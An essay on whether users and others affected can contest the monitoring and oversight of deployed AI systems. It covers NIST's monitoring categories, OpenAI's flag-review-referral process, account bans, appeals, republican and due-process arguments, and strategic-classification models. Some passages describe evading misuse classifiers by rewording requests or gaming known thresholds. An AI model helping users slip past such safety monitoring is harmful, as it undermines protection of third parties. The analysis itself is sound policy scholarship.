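# Whether people can and should contest the monitoring and oversight of deployed AI systems

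## What is monitored when an AI system is in use, and what it means to contest it

Organisations that run AI systems continue to monitor them after release. They log what the systems produce, scan what people type into them and test whether they still perform well. Much of this monitoring concerns software, but some concerns people, such as a subscriber whose conversation triggers an alert, a job applicant scored by a model, or an employee whose chatbot use draws the attention of the security department. These people sometimes object. Whether they can object, whether they should be able to, and whether objecting changes anything are separate questions, and all of them depend on what the monitoring consists of in practice.

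Practitioners do not yet have a settled vocabulary for monitoring AI systems in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to supply one after its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) defines monitoring as any type of measurement, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. It covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, from the time the system is at least partly in operation. Discussing objections requires a definition that includes people, so monitoring here means any measurement or recording of an AI system in use, including the people who interact with it or whom it assesses.

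NIST AI 800-4 has six categories of monitoring but does not sort them by whether they record people. The right-hand column below is a fair guess based on the document's definitions and examples.

| Category | The question in plain words | Does it record people? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still do its job? | Only at the edges, for instance through users' ratings |
| Operational | Is the service up and running steadily? | Hardly: it measures servers, delays and costs |
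| Human factors | How do people use the system, and are its outputs clear and good? | Yes: their behaviour, their feedback, who they are |
| Security | Can someone attack the system or misuse it? | Yes, wherever looking for misuse means reading what users ask for |
| Compliance | Does the system, and its use, keep to laws and rules? | Yes, where the rules bind users, as terms of service do |
| Large-scale impacts | What does the system do to society and human wellbeing? | Often, though mostly in aggregate |

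Workshop participants wanted more monitoring that records people. Human factors made up a larger share of their remarks than of the literature. One participant said that too little is known about who uses a system (children, doctors, people in elder care), which matters because it "changes the stakes". Another regretted not knowing which AI services employees use on their personal devices.

Rao and colleagues also list as a barrier that monitoring may infringe security and privacy. One paper they cite warns that timestamps and details of activity in an incident report could help an outsider identify a user even when the identifier attached to the record reveals nothing. Researchers describe a trade-off between privacy and granularity in Clio, a tool the AI company Anthropic uses to study conversations in aggregate, because more detailed results reveal more private information. Practitioners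 and researchers raised these concerns, but nobody at the workshops measured how often monitoring exposes someone.

NIST also leaves open how to reduce the "monitoring burden on the end user or customer". This question comes from a workshop participant who wanted to spare users some of the work of checking and correcting outputs. The burden of being watched comes up only as the privacy barrier.

### One conversation, from flag to court

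Users are most likely to feel the effects of misuse monitoring, which looks for people who break a provider's rules or use its system to plan harm. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a bzh.life article citing the German newspaper Bild, reports that a 25-year-old analyst discussed his former girlfriend's habits and favourite places with ChatGPT after she left him, and later made explicit threats to rape and kill her. OpenAI's safety systems detected the messages, an employee read them, and the company informed the FBI, which informed investigators in Palm Beach, Florida. A court gave the man eight years' probation, barred him from contacting her or owning firearms, and ordered him to wear an electronic bracelet for two years.

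OpenAI had set out the procedure in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), a statement mainly about users in mental distress. When the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it routes their conversations to a small team of reviewers who can ban accounts. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI "may refer" the case to law enforcement. At that time, it did not refer cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

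A fuller account followed in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), dated 28 April. The stages are these:

1. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers (models trained to sort content into kinds), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material.
2. Trained staff assess whatever the systems flag, together with the surrounding conversation and the user's pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case.
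3. For a bannable offence OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. A limited subset of cases goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. Where it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated in May, lists warnings and limits on sharing content alongside the loss of an account. Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* describes a separate process for requests for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT stops the conversation and shows a warning, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account and email the user its reasons and an appeal link. Repeated violations can lead to permanent closure after a separate review. OpenAI also handles police reports differently for such material, sending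 them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes them on to law enforcement agencies.

Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI changed its wording on law enforcement referrals from "may refer" to "notify", and its criteria no longer require a user to have spelled out a target, a means and a time. The April text still seems to be in force. Rijo (2026) relies on it in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, which takes the figure in its title from an OpenAI post of 30 October. He notes that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to charges, or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, repeat that users who break the rules can lose access.

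Other providers do something similar with fewer published rules. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa counts two voluntary police referrals by Anthropic within six weeks and says the company had published no threshold for either.

### Watching and acting

All these cases involve both monitoring and oversight, which is the authority to act on what monitoring shows by correcting, restricting, sanctioning or stopping. In the analyst's case, the classifier's flag and the reviewer's reading of the messages were monitoring, and the decision to call the FBI was oversight. The same people may do both, as OpenAI's reviewers do when they ban an account. Elsewhere, monitoring happens without oversight, and participants in the NIST workshops asked who could act on any findings.

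The distinction matters because a person can object to either one. A user may accept that software scans for threats and still deny that a company should decide when to involve the police. A user may also dispute the record. In a case Rijo relays, the authorities accused a Brazilian farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the man's queries, which would leave the court without ChatGPT's replies.

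Monitoring can go wrong by flagging an innocent case (a false positive) or by failing to flag a harmful one (a false negative). If monitoring flags a harmful case and nobody acts on it, oversight has failed.

These failures affect different people, so it helps to distinguish four groups. Users deal with the system directly and have accepted its terms, whether or not they read them. People whom AI systems assess, such as workers, job applicants and benefit claimants, may never have used the system, but their files pass through it and whatever monitors it. Third parties, such as the young woman in Florida and the farmer's son, are the people monitoring is meant to protect. The fourth group is the firms, which monitor their users and are themselves monitored by a regulator. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary must publish data on its moderation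 and on users' complaints. One person can belong to several groups, and the groups' interests conflict, as when the woman in Florida needed the scrutiny that her former boyfriend had every reason to avoid.

### Five responses to a closed account

Late in 2026 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Real America's Voice, a conservative television network whose staff used it for research, graphics and coding. According to RedState's *So It Begins* (2026), OpenAI's email named "Election Interference" as the violation but did not say what the network had done. A vice-president of the network said it had received no warning. OpenAI then restored the account, called the closure a mistake and apologised. These details come from the network's side. RedState is a partisan outlet, and it got the email through Just the News, whose programme the network broadcasts. The case still helps distinguish five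 things a person can do about monitoring.

*Contestation* is an explicit demand that those responsible for a decision, system or practice justify, change or end it. In its public statement, the network contested the closure as censorship. It also said that the same thing must be happening to others, so it was contesting how OpenAI enforces its rules as well as the closure of one account.

An *appeal* is narrower. It is a request that someone review and reverse one decision. The network could write to OpenAI's trust and safety address and ask for its account back. Under OpenAI's terms, the company "may reassess" the case, reverses its decision if the appeal succeeds, and may take action against people who misuse the complaints process. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that users in the European Union also have a statutory complaint procedure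 and out-of-court dispute settlement under Articles 20 and 21 of the Act. A successful appeal restores the account but does not change the election rule or the classifier.

*Recourse* is what a person can do to get a different result next time, assuming the decision was correct. For the network, this would have meant finding out which activity had caused the closure and stopping it. Nobody had told the network which activity that was, so it did not know what to change. Recourse would also have been the wrong remedy, since OpenAI later conceded the mistake and the staff would have given up legitimate work because of a faulty judgement.

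*Opting out* means declining monitoring in a way that the operator or the law permits, which usually requires giving up the service. The network would have to cancel its subscription and move its work to another supplier or to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Once the network has been banned, opting out helps only with the next provider.

*Resistance* is avoiding or frustrating monitoring without trying to hold anyone accountable for it. An employee could open a new account under another name, or word requests so that the classifiers don't flag them. OpenAI tries to counter the first tactic by detecting new accounts opened by banned users.

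Contestability means that people can contest what a system or institution does, and that doing so can change the result. Giving people an address to write to does not provide it if the staff there cannot reverse anything. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that end in reversal. It is easy to confuse with the share of all decisions that end in reversal, which is far smaller if few people appeal.

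### Voice, exit and the people who can use them

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways that members or customers respond when an organisation lets them down. They can complain to it, which he called voice, or leave it, which he called exit. Where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, depriving the organisation of its best critics. Contestation and appeal are voice, and opting out is exit. Recourse and resistance fit neither category well, because the person stays and adapts or evades instead of complaining.

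Only some people can exit. A ChatGPT subscriber can switch to a competitor, but a benefits claimant cannot take her claim to a competing office, and a third party whom monitoring failed to protect was never a customer. Claimants and third parties can only use voice or resist.

Whether they can use it depends on their agency, meaning their real ability to choose and act in response to being monitored. A formal right to appeal is only part of that. The television network had airtime, a vice-president to speak for it and a friendly news outlet. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), a Russian report on complaints about sudden bans, describes a subscriber who claimed to have paid for ChatGPT for about four years. The user said OpenAI had rejected two appeals automatically, one in about a minute, and then sent only template replies. Nobody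 has confirmed the story, and the ban may have been correct. Even so, the user had the same formal right to appeal as the network but far fewer resources for pursuing it.

People who lack agency may need representation by someone who speaks or decides for them, with their authorisation or in their name. The farmer's lawyer acts with authorisation. A government that sues on behalf of its residents acts in their name, though some of them may disagree with the suit. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that British Columbia has brought such a case against OpenAI for not alerting the police before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge.

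The province complains that OpenAI did too little, but people also object that monitoring goes too far. OpenAI faced both complaints within days of the August 2025 statement. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, collected objections that it went too far. Critics said that armed police can make a mental health crisis worse, and that pranksters could impersonate someone and type threats to have the police raid that person. A public defender pointed out that criminal defence lawyers write about crimes all the time and depend on confidentiality. Others expected government pressure to widen the scanning. In the same weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), a mother wrote publicly about her 29-year-old daughter, who had asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note. ChatGPT had not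 reported the danger to anyone, and Axios adds that a human therapist would have had a duty to do so.

A firm that gives way to one side gives the other new grounds for complaint. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech organisation whom Al-Sibai quotes, thought the police referrals were an entirely predictable response to the lawsuits and the press campaign against OpenAI, because people had asked for guardrails and got them. With the same detection system, a lower threshold for action catches more dangerous cases and more innocent ones, so the two complaints are partly about where to set that threshold. Better detection, or better review of flagged cases, could in principle address some of both.

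There are four positions in the debate over what to do about this. Supporters of a right to contest hold that anyone affected by monitoring should be able to learn of a decision, demand reasons for it and have it reviewed by a person with the power to change it. Those who would shield oversight hold that monitored people should not be able to weaken or delay it, because some of them are the people it exists to catch and others would be harmed if it failed. Advocates of collective representation hold that individual appeals leave the rules unchanged, and that unions, associations or similar bodies should represent monitored people and help decide what is monitored. Defenders of refusal and resistance hold that some monitoring is illegitimate no matter how good its complaints procedure is, and that people may refuse or obstruct it without asking permission.

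## The case for a right to contest monitoring

Supporters of a right to contest monitoring draw on republican political philosophy and the law of due process. Republican philosophy (as in the Roman republic, not the American party) holds that being free means having no master. Due process law governs how much of a hearing people should get when an institution takes something from them.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done much to revive the republican view. He developed it mainly for states, with side glances at employers and husbands, so applying it to AI monitoring is an extension. The argument runs:

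1. Monitoring backed by sanctions is power over the people monitored.
2. Power over people is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
3. Power is not arbitrary only if the people subject to it can contest it effectively.
4. So monitoring backed by sanctions is legitimate only if the people monitored can contest it effectively.

*The Determinacy of Republican Policy* (Pettit, 2006) defines interference as arbitrary to the extent that nothing forces the person interfering to track the interests of the person affected. These are the interests the affected person is disposed to acknowledge as her own, whatever others think she ought to want. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily, even if it never does. This ability comes in degrees, and shrinks as interfering becomes harder or has worse consequences for the party interfering.

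On this definition, whether power is arbitrary is a question of fact. Two people who disagree about whether OpenAI was right to ban a television network could still agree on whether anything forced the company to consider the network's interests. Interference is not arbitrary when the person subject to it has asked for it, as when Ulysses' sailors keep him tied to the mast on his own instructions.

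### Consent and exit

A provider that reads flagged conversations, closes accounts and calls the police can use what it reads against a user. On Pettit's definition, this gives it power over all its users, including those it will never flag. Some monitoring gives nobody such power, such as measuring server delays, because the provider can't use the results against a user.

One objection is that users accepted the terms of service and can leave. If leaving is easy, it seems odd to say a subscriber is under the provider's power. Pettit's own view of markets gives this objection some support. *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) recounts a challenge from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that if the mere potential to interfere is domination, republicans must oppose market competition. Pettit, however, had approvingly cited Adam Smith's belief that markets could reduce dependency and domination.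 If competition can help a worker escape a bad employer, it can presumably help a subscriber escape a bad chatbot provider.

Consent is the weaker half of the objection, because people who agree to serve a master still have a master. For states, at least, Pettit judges legitimacy by whether citizens share equally in controlling what the state does, not by whether each of them has consented.

Exit is a better check because users can still leave after signing up. But it protects people only from losses they can avoid by leaving. By the time a user learns of a police referral, cancelling the subscription won't help. Leaving would not have shortened the Brazilian farmer's time in custody. Exit does even less for job applicants and benefit claimants, who may never have agreed to anything.

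The objection therefore succeeds in some cases. A casual chatbot user is barely dominated if there are several similar chatbots to choose from, they have no files stored with the one they use, and the worst they have to fear is a closed account. The claim to contest monitoring grows stronger as leaving becomes harder and the sanctions more severe.

### Why good intentions are not enough, and whether firms count

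Republican theorists have long argued that people who are treated well can still be dependent on whoever has power over them. The same argument applies to the defence, which providers could offer, that their safety staff are conscientious and that monitoring protects people. Pettit (2019) develops it in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* through the example of a benevolent despot, whose subjects may enjoy every liberty they want, but only for as long as the despot wants them to. A ruler of settled virtue would treat them well more reliably, but they would still be dependent, because even virtuous people can become corrupt or act against their better judgement.

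One of Pettit's historical examples fits account bans well. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act after American complaints, while declaring that it had full power to make laws binding the colonies. The colonists were still angry, because Parliament could pass a similar act again. OpenAI restored the television network's account and apologised, but if nothing constrains OpenAI's next decision, the network is in much the same position as the colonists.

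Pettit's chapter is about states, though. A firm has no monopoly on force, and it owns the machines it runs. Anderson (2022), in *Equality and Freedom in the Workplace*, sets out two objections to mandatory rights for workers that also apply to rights for users: such rights restrict both sides' freedom of contract, and they restrict what owners may do with their property. By the same reasoning, a mandatory right to appeal could make a provider keep serving someone it distrusts, and could deny customers the choice of a cheaper service without appeals.

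Anderson explains that these objections assume workers get something in return for each unwelcome term, either because the parties bargain or because employers compete. That assumption poorly describes how people sign up for a chatbot, since hardly anyone negotiates a discount for having their conversations scanned. The property objection is harder to dismiss, but even owners must follow rules about how they treat customers, so the objection doesn't settle what those rules should be.

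Pettit's theory does cover private power, but with a different test. The state's interference is non-arbitrary if something forces the state to track the interests that citizens share, whereas a private party must track the interests of the particular person it interferes with. That seems to hold OpenAI to a stricter standard than the FBI, which is awkward because the analyst in Florida who threatened his former girlfriend would probably not have said that being reported was in his interest.

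This difficulty has two solutions. Pettit's theory protects only choices that each person can exercise without harming others, which excludes planning a rape. Alternatively, public law could set the rules on threats, so that the firm would apply a standard responsive to citizens' common interests. Neither solution settles whether a particular user was planning anything, which is what an innocent user would need to contest.

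In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Abiri gives a different argument that private firms need checks. He argues that companies already govern when they set rules for speech and access, whatever their legal form. By legitimacy he means people's belief that someone exercises power rightfully, whereas Pettit means that the exercise of power is morally justified, so a firm could have one kind of legitimacy without the other. Abiri also sees limits to company appeals. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, can improve how Meta moderates speech, but it can't explain why Meta should have so much power over speech.

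Pettit also concedes that the state may have reason not to regulate a workplace that contains domination, if leaving it unregulated brings enough prosperity or enough freedom from domination elsewhere. A government could therefore accept the argument about chatbot bans and still exempt small providers because the cost of compliance would drive them out of business. The argument supports a moral claim against the firm more strongly than it supports a law.

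### Elections and majorities

Even if monitoring is power and power must not be arbitrary, we still need a reason to think the people monitored must be able to contest it themselves. Elected governments appoint regulators, who can fine firms or change their rules. If the public dislikes how AI companies monitor users, it can vote for a government that will restrain them.

Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that elections guard against only one of the two mistakes a government can make. The first is missing a policy that the public has good reason to want, and competition for votes encourages politicians to find such policies. The second is adopting a policy that serves only a faction. Elections may even cause the second, when a majority overrides a minority or well-connected insiders hide what they are doing. To prevent it, people need to be able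 to challenge individual decisions, with "some prospect of success", before an impartial judge.

Pettit compares the electorate to the author of a newspaper article and individual challengers to its editors. Editors influence articles they never touch, because writers know an editor could step in. In the same way, the prospect of appeals could lead a provider to write clearer rules, even if few users ever appeal. Editors also issue guidelines so that they have less to correct later. A provider could likewise publish its monitoring criteria and consult users before a new classifier goes live.

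This reply depends on a broad idea of democracy. Pettit (2025), in *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, acknowledges that political scientists have long defined democracy as choosing rulers through competitive elections, but he considers that definition too narrow. Pettit (2024) points to Athens, which held hardly any elections and still counted as a democracy because it gave control to ordinary people. But even under the electoral definition, a vote every few years on hundreds of issues at once won't get one person's account reopened.

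A more damaging objection is that contestation is only one check among several. On Pettit's definition, anything that makes arbitrary interference difficult reduces domination. Encryption that stopped a provider's staff from reading conversations would leave users with less to contest, as would a legal ban on sharing conversations with employers. The claim that power is non-arbitrary *only* if people can contest it is therefore too strong in general. It is more convincing where someone must use judgement, as OpenAI's reviewers do when they decide whether a threat is credible. No technical limit can make that decision, and somebody has to be able to complain when the reviewers get it wrong.

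Majorities can also object to a right to contest monitoring, because most people may want providers to detect stalkers and a determined minority could obstruct this with repeated challenges. Pettit's answer is that challengers can have their objection judged but cannot veto the decision. They must show that reasons the whole community accepts as relevant do not support the decision. Someone who simply dislikes threat detection will lose, but a defence lawyer whom a classifier flags for discussing a client's crime has a reason that others can recognise. Where shared reasons don't settle a dispute, Pettit would leave it to a fair procedure such as a vote or an impartial umpire.

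His early example of contestation, the Roman tribunes, is less reassuring because they did have a veto. Even without a veto, minorities can cause delay by bringing many hopeless cases. The answer to the majority's complaint therefore depends on how quickly reviewers can dismiss weak challenges and whether monitoring continues in the meantime.

This scheme is harder to apply to people who think that monitoring does too little. British Columbia's suit against OpenAI, for instance, is about an omission. Pettit relies mainly on elections to identify missing policies, although he expects some proposals to come from the forums where people bring challenges. His theory gives potential victims a strong claim to protection from private domination, but a less obvious claim to challenge a provider's failure to act.

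Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a legitimate state should offer ways to contest its laws, and that citizens should contest them only within the system. He counts civil disobedience as working within the system if people break the law openly and accept the punishment, which would exclude secretly evading a ban.

### Due process and the banned subscriber

Republican theory explains why people should be able to contest monitoring but says little about how much procedure they should get. American courts have a test for that. It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and giving him a chance to reply in writing. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

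1. The private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose.
2. The risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far additional safeguards would probably reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. The Court thought medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision on paper, and he could have had a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won. The parties also disputed how often the agency made mistakes. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent for appealed reconsideration decisions but 3.3 per cent overall, and the Court declined to treat such figures as proof either way.

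The constitutional guarantee binds only governments, so a ChatGPT subscriber can't invoke *Mathews* against OpenAI. The three factors are still useful for thinking about the paying subscriber from the Russian report, if that unconfirmed story is true.

The subscriber usually has less at stake than a disabled person whose income is at risk. The subscriber could lose stored conversations and disrupt work that depends on the service, and may also face a damaging accusation. Far more would be at stake if the provider had also contacted the police.

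The missing reasons matter most for the risk of error. Eldridge knew why the agency thought he had recovered, so he could send evidence that he hadn't. A user who doesn't know which messages caused the ban can't explain that they came from a crime novel. Stating the reason is therefore a valuable safeguard, and it also makes a later human review more useful.

The burdens on the provider include reviewers' time and the risk that abusers will learn from detailed reasons how to avoid detection. Holding a hearing before every ban would also let dangerous users stay active in the meantime. But *Mathews* suggests a less burdensome arrangement, in which the institution acts first and reviews the decision soon afterwards.

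In an invented example, a provider closes 1,000 paid accounts, 50 of them by mistake, and each mistake costs the user $500. The provider tells users why it closed their accounts, and 100 appeal, including 25 who were banned by mistake. Human review costs $30 per appeal and reinstates those 25. The provider spends $3,000 to prevent $12,500 in losses to users, so the reviews are worth having. If each mistake cost the user only $100, the reviews would prevent $2,500 in losses, which is less than they cost. Reinstating one dangerous user by mistake could also cause more harm than the reviews prevent.

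The factors favour giving the paying subscriber a short statement of reasons and a prompt human review after the account closes, but not a hearing beforehand. The case for reasons and review is weaker for a free account that someone has just opened to send spam.

This reasoning overlooks the indignity of being punished without knowing why, because it values an explanation only if the explanation improves the result. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made a similar criticism in the year of the decision. Pettit avoids this problem by objecting to the unchecked power itself, but his argument is therefore vague about when another safeguard would be too burdensome.

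### Extending the right to private AI decisions

Law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that due-process values justify an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. American proposals at the time relied mostly on audits and impact assessments, which may reduce errors across a system but give someone who has received a bad decision no way to reopen it. European law combined system-wide regulation with individual rights, and Kaminski and Urban wanted the United States to consider doing the same.

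They also recognised the difficulties. Handling challenges could use up some of the savings that make automation attractive. Reviewers may trust the machine too much and the person complaining too little. And people who aren't told about a decision won't know there is anything to contest.

Their classification of contestation rights asks two questions. Does the law lay down exact steps (a rule), or does it set a general requirement and leave the details open (a standard)? And does it provide only a procedure, or also a substantive right that defines what counts as a wrong decision? Four existing schemes illustrate the combinations:

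| | Mainly a procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The right to contest automated decisions under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | The EU "right to be forgotten", under which people ask search engines to remove results about them |
| Rule | Notice and takedown for online copyright complaints under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Disputes over credit card charges under the US Fair Credit Billing Act |

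Under this classification, OpenAI's promise to banned users that it "may reassess" a case resembles a very loose standard with no substantive right attached. Someone disputing a credit card charge is in a much stronger position because the law defines billing errors, sets deadlines for the card issuer and stops it from collecting the disputed amount while it investigates. A similar rule for chatbot bans might define wrongful account closure, set a deadline for review and let users download their files in the meantime.

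Rules also have drawbacks. Clear deadlines help honest users, but they also help people who file complaints in bulk. A fixed procedure may work poorly for cases involving either spam accounts or suspected stalkers.

### What a working right would include

Abiri offers a practical test for whether contestation works. Someone affected by an AI-backed decision should be able to see how to challenge it and get a prompt, impartial reconsideration, and the explanation and remedy should make sense under the institution's published rules. He cites Pettit for the underlying idea that contestation keeps authority answerable.

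Abiri breaks the test into three requirements. People need an accessible way to complain, with clear instructions and help where needed. They need a review by a body that others recognise as impartial. In a private firm, this could be an internal unit separate from the original decision-makers, with an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it. They also need remedies that repair the harm and lead the institution to change faulty rules. Deadlines should be short, silence should not count as a refusal, and reviewers should have guaranteed access to the records.

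If the Russian-language subscriber's account is true, the company's process would fail this test despite having an appeals channel. A rejection after about a minute is prompt, but it's hard to believe anyone reconsidered the case, and template replies explain nothing. Abiri warns against appeals like this, which lead people to see the process as a performance. His test can't show whether the original ban was correct, because a user who deserved a ban may still not have received a fair review.

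Adding an appeals form to a finished system may not be enough to pass. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed research from 2016 to 2021 and concluded that developers should plan for contestation from the start. They define contestable AI as open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, including while developers are designing it. Their framework has five system features, which would mean roughly the following for account bans:

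- *Built-in safeguards.* A second automated system checks the first, and a person examines the case if the two disagree.
- *Interactive control.* The user can supply missing context, such as a professional reason for asking about weapons.
- *Explanations.* The user learns what the provider decided and why it considers the decision justified. Records of the inputs, the rules and the state of the model allow a reviewer to reconstruct what happened.
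- *Human review on request.* The reviewer has the authority to reverse the ban and access to more information than the classifier had.
- *Tools for outside scrutiny.* Users and independent organisations can examine how the whole system performs.

Alfrink and colleagues also recommend six development practices to accompany these features. Developers should set limits before building the system, argue openly with affected people about how it represents them, and test it both during development and after release. They should also teach people what the system can and can't do, and submit to outside oversight. The paper presents these features and practices as a preliminary framework for others to test. The recommendations are plausible, but the paper doesn't show that they work.

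One of the framework's stricter requirements is that contestation include a real exchange of arguments. A user's statement that nobody answers does not meet it, and neither does a second automated decision. Meeting it could be expensive for a provider with millions of users. Human reviewers can also be biased enough to do worse than the machine, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing the results of human and automated decisions. A separate reason to allow contestation is that human review can catch a system's mistakes and successful appeals can show developers what to fix.

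Even a well-designed appeal places much of the work on the person affected by the mistake. Most procedures also handle cases one at a time, so users with the same problem may never learn of each other. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publicising individual appeals so people can compare how the institution treated them, and allowing third parties to act on people's behalf.

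## The case for shielding oversight from the people it watches

A right to contest monitoring protects guilty people as well as innocent ones, so a stalker can demand reasons and a review just as a novelist can. People who would shield oversight accept that monitoring makes mistakes, but they argue that contestation can do more harm than the mistakes it corrects, and that much of this harm falls on people outside the dispute. They claim that people who know a detection rule adapt to it, that delay endangers third parties, that mass appeals can overwhelm reviewers, and that the best-resourced parties, such as a company under investigation with good lawyers, use contestation to weaken oversight.

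### Adapting to a known rule

The first claim has a standard mathematical model. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts how well the child will do at school, so a school could use it to select pupils. But parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads, and the number would no longer predict much.

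The model is a game between Jury, who sets a rule, and Contestant, whom the rule judges. Jury first publishes a rule *f*, which gives each person either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant then decides whether to change their features from *x* to *y*, at a cost of *c(x, y)*, and chooses the *y* that makes *f(y) − c(x, y)* largest. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises *f* by 2, so people change only if it costs them less than 2. Jury wants the rule's verdict on the altered features to match the truth about the person before the change.

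In an invented example, a provider monitors 1,000 accounts, 100 of which serve a harmful purpose. Software gives each account a risk score. Half of the harmful accounts score 85 and half score 65. Of the harmless accounts, 20 score 55 and the rest score 30. If the provider flags every score of 60 or more and nobody knows the rule, it catches every harmful account and flags no harmless ones.

Now the provider publishes the rule. Avoiding a flag is worth $10 to each user, and lowering a score costs $1 a point. The users at 65 pay $6 to get down to 59, while those at 85 would have to pay $26, so they don't try. Accuracy falls only from 100 to 95 per cent, but half of the harmful accounts are no longer flagged.

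The provider can anticipate this by flagging scores of 50 or more. Users at 65 would now have to pay $16 each to avoid being flagged, so they don't. The rule is fully accurate again, but the 20 harmless users at 55 must each pay $6 to avoid being flagged.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can get close to the best achievable accuracy when the costs of adapting have a simple structure, as they do with books. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of spammers' costs. It beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little. With arbitrary costs, however, finding the best rule is computationally intractable, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes. A provider also needs a rough estimate of the costs, which is easier to make for spammers than for someone planning violence.

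### The cost of secrecy

The provider could keep its rule secret instead. Hardt and colleagues accepted that some systems might need secrecy, but doubted that it would work reliably, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from results. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people have to guess the rule.

Suppose the provider secretly uses the stricter threshold of 50 while users believe it is 60. The harmful users at 65 make the effort to lower their scores to 59, and the provider still catches them. The 20 harmless users at 55 think they are safe and do nothing, so the provider flags them too.

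| Threshold | What users believe | Harmful accounts missed | Harmless accounts flagged | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | They know nothing about the rule | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | They know it is 60 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 50 | They know it is 50 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | They think it is 60 | 0 | 20 | 98% |

Ghalme and colleagues define the *price of opacity* as the error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus the error rate when they respond to the rule itself. With a threshold of 50, these rates are 2 per cent and zero, so the price of opacity is two percentage points.

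They also prove that secrecy must reduce accuracy if wrong guesses about the rule change the results of enough people. Let *E* be the share of people whose result changes, and *e* the error rate of the open rule. The changes can correct errors for at most a share *e* of people, because the open rule made no other errors. The rest, at least *E − e*, are new errors. Secrecy therefore adds at least *E − 2e* to the error rate, which is positive when *E* is more than twice *e*.

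They then simulated applicants' behaviour using 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. The simulated lender used Hardt and colleagues' method, which assumes that applicants know the rule. When applicants did know it, the lender was about as accurate as an ordinary model judging people who hadn't adapted. When applicants had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, accuracy was about nine points lower, and it was still about four points lower when each applicant had seen 4,096 examples. Creditworthy applicants with little information often missed out on loans they would have got under an open rule, which puts people with few contacts at a disadvantage.

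These results don't show that secrecy always backfires. The lender did badly because it designed its rule for applicants who knew the rule, then kept it secret. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender able to predict applicants' guesses could learn a good rule, and that secrecy sometimes reduces the lender's errors (a negative "price of opacity"). In the table, a secret threshold of 60 works perfectly as long as nobody guesses it.

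Threat detection also differs from lending because honest borrowers try to meet the lender's criteria, while most chatbot users don't think about a classifier's threshold. Keeping the criteria secret therefore probably reduces accuracy less in detecting violent threats than in lending. The exceptions are users such as crime novelists and defence lawyers, who would gladly add context if they knew what had caused the flag.

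Another reply, from *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), is that significant gaming is usually possible only when a system relies on weak proxies for what it is meant to measure. Books in the home, for example, are a weak proxy for ability. A borrower's repayment record is a better proxy for reliability, because the main way to improve it is to repay loans. This reply applies less well to violent threats, because a provider has little evidence of what someone intends except what they type.

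### Delay and overload

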